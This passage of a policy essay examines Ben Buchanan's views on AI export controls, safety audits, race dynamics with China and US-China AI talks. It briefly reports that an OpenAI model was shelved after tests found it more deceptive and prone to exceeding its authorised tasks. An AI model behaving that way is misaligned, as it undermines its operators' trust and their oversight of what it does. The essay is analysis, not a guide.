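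### The Geneva meeting

Biden's executive order also committed the government to promoting AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". Buchanan cites that line when people call his approach to China purely hostile. He can also cite his part in the talks on AI that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open. He was among the American officials who met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

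The Geneva talks produced little in public. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare that statement, but neither government has shown that they did, and each side was giving up something it probably did not want.

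Buchanan told Klein he saw no contradiction between being proud of the export controls and going to Geneva to talk about safety. The two policies are compatible in principle, since rivals have often negotiated about weapons while withholding technology from each other. But the controls gave the Chinese delegation a grievance to bring to the Geneva meeting. The US and Chinese governments opened a new dialogue on AI in 2026.

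### Nuclear power

Klein offered nuclear power as a counterexample to the railways. It also held extraordinary promise, and every country might have wanted to lead in it. Most of its accidents killed few people, but they badly frightened the public. Advocates of nuclear power believe governments responded by regulating the industry until it was "largely strangled in the crib". Klein said AI will go wrong too, and will also "go weird", and he asked what arrangements would let people feel comfortable carrying on afterwards.

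Buchanan called that a profound question and did not dispute the history. He said the administration had built institutions with technical expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute, and had kept nearly everything voluntary. This addresses the fear that Biden's officials were already stifling AI, but it doesn't explain what would stop a frightened Congress from doing so after a disaster, when voluntary testing might look very inadequate.

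He could have made better use of the example of nuclear power, which shows the danger of heavy rules written after an accident but also gives a reason to have good rules before one. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, and American utilities had already been cancelling reactors for some years because of rising costs and weak demand. But the accident made the industry's recovery much harder, and the regulator did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. A safety measure that prevented the accident would have been worth a great deal to the industry, even if it had delayed several plants.

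Klein also complained about the scale of the response. He said people tell him that the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but when he asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". Apart from the chip controls, the Biden administration had asked for safety data and set up a voluntary institute. It had little to offer on lost jobs, and Buchanan admitted that he was dissatisfied with the usual answer of retraining. The newsletter Understanding AI responded to the interview with *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a title that extends the criticism well beyond Buchanan. From the left, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited the interview in arguing that both administrations had acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI.

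Buchanan replied that officials need some understanding of what a policy will do before they adopt it. He said a person can see that powerful AI is coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. He argued that chip controls were worth adopting early because they would help in many possible futures, while new institutions would let the next administration decide the rest. This is a respectable defence of caution in making rules, but he gave uncertainty much less weight when he restricted chip exports to the whole of China, a measure whose effects were also large and uncertain. He was more willing to act on a forecast when the burden fell mostly on China and Nvidia than when it might fall on American AI developers.

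### Risks to people who are not users

The railway argument works best when the person who might get hurt is also the customer. Passengers could stay at home, so companies had a commercial reason to fit air brakes to passenger trains, and many did so long before the law required it. On freight trains, the men at risk on the roofs were employees with little power to refuse the work. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in 1889 that more than 2,000 railway workers had died on the job in a single year. Freight cars also travelled over many companies' lines in mixed trains, so one company gained little from fitting brakes until the others did too. Air brakes became standard on freight trains only after the 1893 law required them.

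The most serious dangers of AI resemble those on the freight trains. If somebody uses a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never chose to use that model. Customers may prefer a version with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer requests. A company that spends heavily to prevent such a disaster therefore bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

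Buchanan recognises this problem. He told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is to manage tail risks, which are unlikely but extreme, when they affect everyone and perhaps nobody else has an incentive to address them. He named bioterrorism and cyber attacks. This is a sound case for regulation, but it differs from his railway argument, because a measure against bioterrorism would be worth having even if it slowed every AI company down a little and won none of them any customers.

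The two arguments are partly connected, because harm to bystanders can cause public anger that hurts the industry. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its own reactors, though nothing had gone wrong at them. AI companies as a group therefore have a strong interest in preventing a disaster. But each would suffer only part of the backlash from its own mistake, and a careful company could suffer badly from another's. Rules that bind all of them could protect the industry's speed in the long run, which no company can do alone.

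### From voluntary tests to audits

By 2026 Buchanan wanted rules of that kind. With Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, he warned in the *New York Times* that Washington lacked a strong plan for AI's dangers while it competed with authoritarian powers (Ball and Buchanan (2026), *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*). According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models, carried out by independent experts under government oversight. This is a considerable change from March 2025, when Buchanan stressed to Klein how little the Biden administration required of companies, and it partly answers Klein's complaint.

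An audit could build trust that the reporting rule could not. Companies have good reasons to keep many details of their security and testing secret, and few customers could interpret them anyway. An auditor with access to those details can tell a hospital or an army whether a developer's claims are true.

The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile reply, argues that audits would protect the largest companies because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can easily pay for compliance and a start-up with seven engineers cannot. It also objects that most qualified auditors work for those companies or depend on their money, and that Buchanan advises Anthropic while using its Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, as his main evidence of danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge about the Biden administration. He said its officials told him in May 2024 that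 they would confine AI to two or three large companies. Buchanan, who met Andreessen once, pointed Klein to the executive order's long section on competition.

The objection about start-ups is weaker than it looks, because a start-up with seven engineers is unlikely to be training a frontier model. The shortage of independent auditors is a more serious problem. Buchanan's tie to Anthropic is a fair reason to look for other evidence about Mythos, and the Trump administration's reaction provides some. Its officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but changed course after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, as Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something*. By May they were reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release, a plan that Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*.

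### Does safety cost speed?

The best recent evidence for Buchanan's view is what the government did without a settled safety process. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it could not provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard way to evaluate such models and respond in proportion. A working system of audits might have settled the matter with less disruption. Biden's reporting rule alone would not have done so, because it gave officials information but no graduated remedies.

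Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, makes a more modest claim than Buchanan does, which is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A country could accept this and still expect regulation to slow it down somewhat.

In 2023, Klein said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the way to slow AI down was to force it to be better, by setting safety standards that developers must meet before release.

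OpenAI's recent experience supports Klein on releases. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the delay was short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in mid-November. The faults were also of the railway kind, since a company that uses an AI agent suffers directly if the agent deceives it. Releasing the earlier model might have hurt OpenAI more through lost trust than it helped by saving time.

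Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Customers keep what they already have, but the company gives up time that a competitor can use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so a pause of several weeks at one company may slow overall progress very little. It may also improve safety very little, unless Anthropic uses the weeks well.

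Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outside testing resembles the audits that Ball and Buchanan had asked for in May, but the wait is meant to slow development. If American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and Chinese companies never paused, three or four full waits could use up the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. Amodei opposes a general moratorium, but a required wait raises the same worry to a lesser degree.

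Much of the disagreement comes from using "speed" for both the development of new models and the adoption of existing ones. A proposal in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* separates the two by restricting only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, while slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Buchanan's railway argument is mostly about adoption, where it is fairly persuasive, but it gives little reason to think that a required wait would make development faster. The publisher's description of the book by Buchanan and Collins presents speed and caution as opposed in every choice, which is a more candid account of the conflict than Buchanan gave Klein.

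Buchanan does not appear to have commented publicly on Anthropic's delay or Amodei's proposals, and his work for the company is not evidence that he agrees with them. He came closest in March 2025, more than a year before either, when he told Klein that the export controls would give the United States a lead. Ideally, he said, the country would use that lead for safety, for coordination that might include China, and for "not rushing ahead". He did not say how much of the lead he would be willing to give up.

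## Does treating AI as a race make it less safe?

Buchanan hopes the United States will use part of its lead to work on safety, which assumes that a country in the lead will feel able to slow down. Critics of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country wins by getting there first, doubt that it will.

Researchers who model AI races mathematically argue that racing rewards developers for cutting corners. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, worries more that talk of a race will provoke the rival it describes. In 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely similarly accused Washington's China hawks of manufacturing an arms race. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, the writer Robert Wright calls for new forms of international governance in his 2026 book, *The God Test*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,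 which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, says the race narrative gives AI companies an argument against regulation.

Transformer names Buchanan among the officials behind the export controls. The other critics mostly address the race framing in general, and some of their criticism does not apply to Buchanan, since he does not think a country should stake everything on superintelligence. But Klein raised the complaint about provocation with him in person.

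### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), gives a simple model of the argument about cutting corners. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

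A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, taking fewer precautions to make up for its lower capability. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the rival. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the rival then gets 1 − *e*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better to cut its precautions and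 overtake. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Either halving the enmity to 0.5 or doubling the lead to 0.6 would raise safety to 0.6 and reduce the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues modeled teams of developers, not countries, and did not apply their model to export controls or to Buchanan. If the United States and China are treated as the teams, the model supports Buchanan on the value of a lead and his critics on the danger of hostility. It also implies that export controls make the leader safer only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can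 measure enmity between governments on such a scale, so the model can't settle the dispute. But a case that the controls make AI safer has to consider their effect on enmity as well as whether they hold China back, which is what Buchanan mostly argues about.

More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are known. This matters because the closest rivals of a leading American AI company are other American companies. Chip controls don't widen its lead over them, so a company could be far ahead of every Chinese developer and still feel pressure to cut its testing short. Rules that bind all American developers, like the audits Buchanan now supports, would reduce that pressure more than a larger lead over China would.

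### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model choose once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out this limit and the model's assumption that a disaster would hurt everyone equally. The model also has only one prize, whereas Buchanan's contests for markets and military adoption have no end point.

The model also assumes that safety measures slow a team down. That assumption fits precautions against bioterrorism better than the railway-style measures Buchanan has in mind, which a team would have little reason to skip.

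One of its odder results is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, but this assumes that the teams can't attack each other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the chip controls, warns that governments unsure how close the other side is to AGI might consider striking its data centres. Secrecy looks much less safe if such attacks are possible.

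*IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a later model, lets rivals bargain over time. The country that is behind may agree not to pursue one risky technology if the leader shares other discoveries. It can go back to racing if the leader stops, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards for being first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a country just behind would rather try to win, while one far behind could not credibly threaten to resume the race.

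A very large American lead could make it harder to secure the cooperation with China that Buchanan hopes for, which is awkward for his position. The bargain also requires the leader to share technology. The United States could offer something other than chips, but Buchanan has said little about what that might be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which fear of coming second can keep players racing however large the catastrophe they might cause. Such a danger would normally be a reason to wait, but a player that expects its rival to go ahead will face it either way, so waiting mainly gives up the chance of winning. Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests that real companies are somewhat freer to wait than the model's players, though the delay was short.

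### How Beijing reads the chip controls

In these models the rivalry already exists, but critics who worry about provocation think American policy can increase it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but argues that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. If so, a government can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when choosing its own.

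In March 2025, Klein asked Buchanan whether trying to cut off China's access to chips had made it a more intense competitor. Klein said he did not want to be naive about the Chinese Communist Party, which he said wants the next era to be a Chinese one, and that perhaps nothing could be done about that. But he thought it was "pretty damn antagonistic" to try to deny China the chips for such an important technology. Buchanan answered that refusing to sell a country the most advanced technology in the world is not a declaration of war, or even of a cold war. He had said earlier that the chip controls appealed to him partly because they could slow China without making the arms race worse.

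When Klein asked whether Beijing understood the controls that way, Buchanan mentioned his early academic work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, he had applied the idea to hacking. A state may break into a rival's network defensively, for example to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. The rival discovers the intruder but cannot tell whether it came to gather information or to prepare an attack, because the same access can serve both. So the rival assumes the worst and breaks into more networks itself.

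Chip controls create a similar uncertainty. The same chips can train a medical model or help design a weapon, so Beijing can't tell from the rules whether Washington fears Chinese weapons or Chinese growth. But the controls are less alarming than an intrusion in other ways. They withhold chips without breaking into anything, and they are public, so Chinese officials can read exactly which chips their companies may not buy.

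Klein made the better objection that he did not think the Chinese had misunderstood. He reminded Buchanan that they had just agreed Washington's dominant view was that America must get to this technology before China does. The security dilemma is most tragic when both states want only to be safe and misread each other. Better communication will help less if one of them intends to stay ahead and the other knows it. In September 2022, a few weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should maintain as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, so a Chinese official who concluded that Washington wanted to hold China back was reading the speech correctly.

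Buchanan more or less conceded this. He said he was sure the Chinese did see it that way, and pointed to the Geneva talks. But the controls could have made the arms race worse even though the two governments were still talking.

Some evidence suggests that the chip controls did make the rivalry worse. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The Cairo Review counts China's later restrictions on rare earths as retaliation too, though those came during a tariff war and probably had more than one cause. The essay also argues that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. This is speculative, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI. But the controls do remove one reason for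 restraint, because a country that can't buy the best Taiwanese chips loses less if a war stops their production.

China's effort to make its own chips is weaker evidence that the controls provoked Beijing, because that effort began long before the controls. They did, however, give Beijing a reason to speed it up.

Talk of a race may do harm even without the controls. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by announcing a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, about a document Buchanan did not write, but it illustrates how the framing could make China less careful by weakening the people there who want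 more caution.

### Who benefits from the race?

For years, American companies have cited the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition could mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the argument about China may not have been decisive.

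Transformer also describes cases in which companies used China to argue for government help. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, to support requests such as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

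This is good evidence that the argument is useful to companies, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. The same argument can also support opposite policies. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic argues that America wins by keeping the best chips from China. Buchanan uses competition with China as a reason for mandatory audits, which most of the companies' campaigns tried to prevent.

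Buchanan told ChinaTalk that corporate lobbying is a legitimate part of democracy but can also weaken national security, and that his colleagues pushed back against it. His main example is Nvidia, which opposed the chip controls. It is easier to resist a company that disagrees with you, and harder to judge how much influence the companies that agreed with him had. He told Klein that the AI labs hardly ever lobbied him for particular policies. Mostly they told him that powerful AI was coming soon, that the government should prepare, and that they would need a lot of electricity. This may not have felt like lobbying, but an AI company benefits more from a belief that AGI is near than from most individual policies.

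### CSET and its funder

The worry about influence extends to CSET, the research centre where Buchanan worked. Transformer, relying on a report in *Wired*, traces the key work on the export controls to several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which had also given $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. The Cairo Review gives a similar account of former CSET officials but does not name Buchanan in it.

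The funding proves less than it might seem to, because the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this and takes nearly the opposite view of the race. The Cairo Review makes a more serious criticism, that the policy's designers did not consult enough people who knew China's politics and the chip industry's supply chains. Buchanan's account partly fits this. He told ChinaTalk that few people cared about AI when his small group arrived at the White House in 2021. Other departments debated the controls, but officials who knew little about AI were poorly placed to challenge the forecast behind the policy.

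The group's ideas have also spread to industry. Chhabra now speaks for Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he divides the race into the frontier, global diffusion and adoption, almost exactly as Buchanan does. Because former colleagues often think alike, Anthropic's agreement with Buchanan adds little independent support for his view, though it is not a sign of bad faith.

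### Is there a race at all?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's evidence is that Beijing's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

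The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. These companies spend far less than American ones, but that could be due to a shortage of chips and capital just as easily as a lack of interest.

The evidence that Beijing cares more about adopting AI than about building AGI counts heavily against the view that the two governments are racing to build AGI first. It weakens Buchanan's argument much less. His greatest fear is that another country will put AI to use faster than America does, and a Chinese government with those priorities is close to the rival he describes.

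The rivalry also doesn't depend on anyone calling it a race. China and the United States were breaking into each other's networks long before large language models existed. Buchanan told ChinaTalk about a paper in which Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to China had used AI to carry out key parts of their operations autonomously. He advises the company but said he had nothing to do with the paper. He is less sure about Chinese AI companies' ties to the military. The Cairo Review maintains that the leading Chinese developers have little or no connection with the armed forces. Buchanan noted that a US government list identifies Tencent as aiding the Chinese military, but said he would love to know how far it, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek work with the state. That is a large gap in his knowledge after four years of making policy on the subject. It is a reason to describe the threat more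 carefully than politicians usually do, though it doesn't make the controls wrong, since a government might reasonably act before it is certain.

### The talks of 2026

Treating China as a rival has not ruled out cooperation on safety, since the two governments agreed on a little in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), confirms both measures and says the next exchange would take place in November. The White House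 now calls the technology "super intelligence", while Beijing still calls it AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

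The timing supports Buchanan's claim that talks can go on alongside controls. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again on Monday of that week, and the leaders still met on Thursday. The Cairo Review predicted in 2025 that American policy would continue to block progress on international AI safety. That prediction now looks too strong.

But neither government gave up much. Under a ban on fully autonomous attacks, both armed forces would keep a control that their commanders probably want anyway. An incident channel helps clear up misunderstandings but doesn't reduce the temptation to skip tests. Nothing announced in September or November limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's models. Bessent himself said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence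 against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
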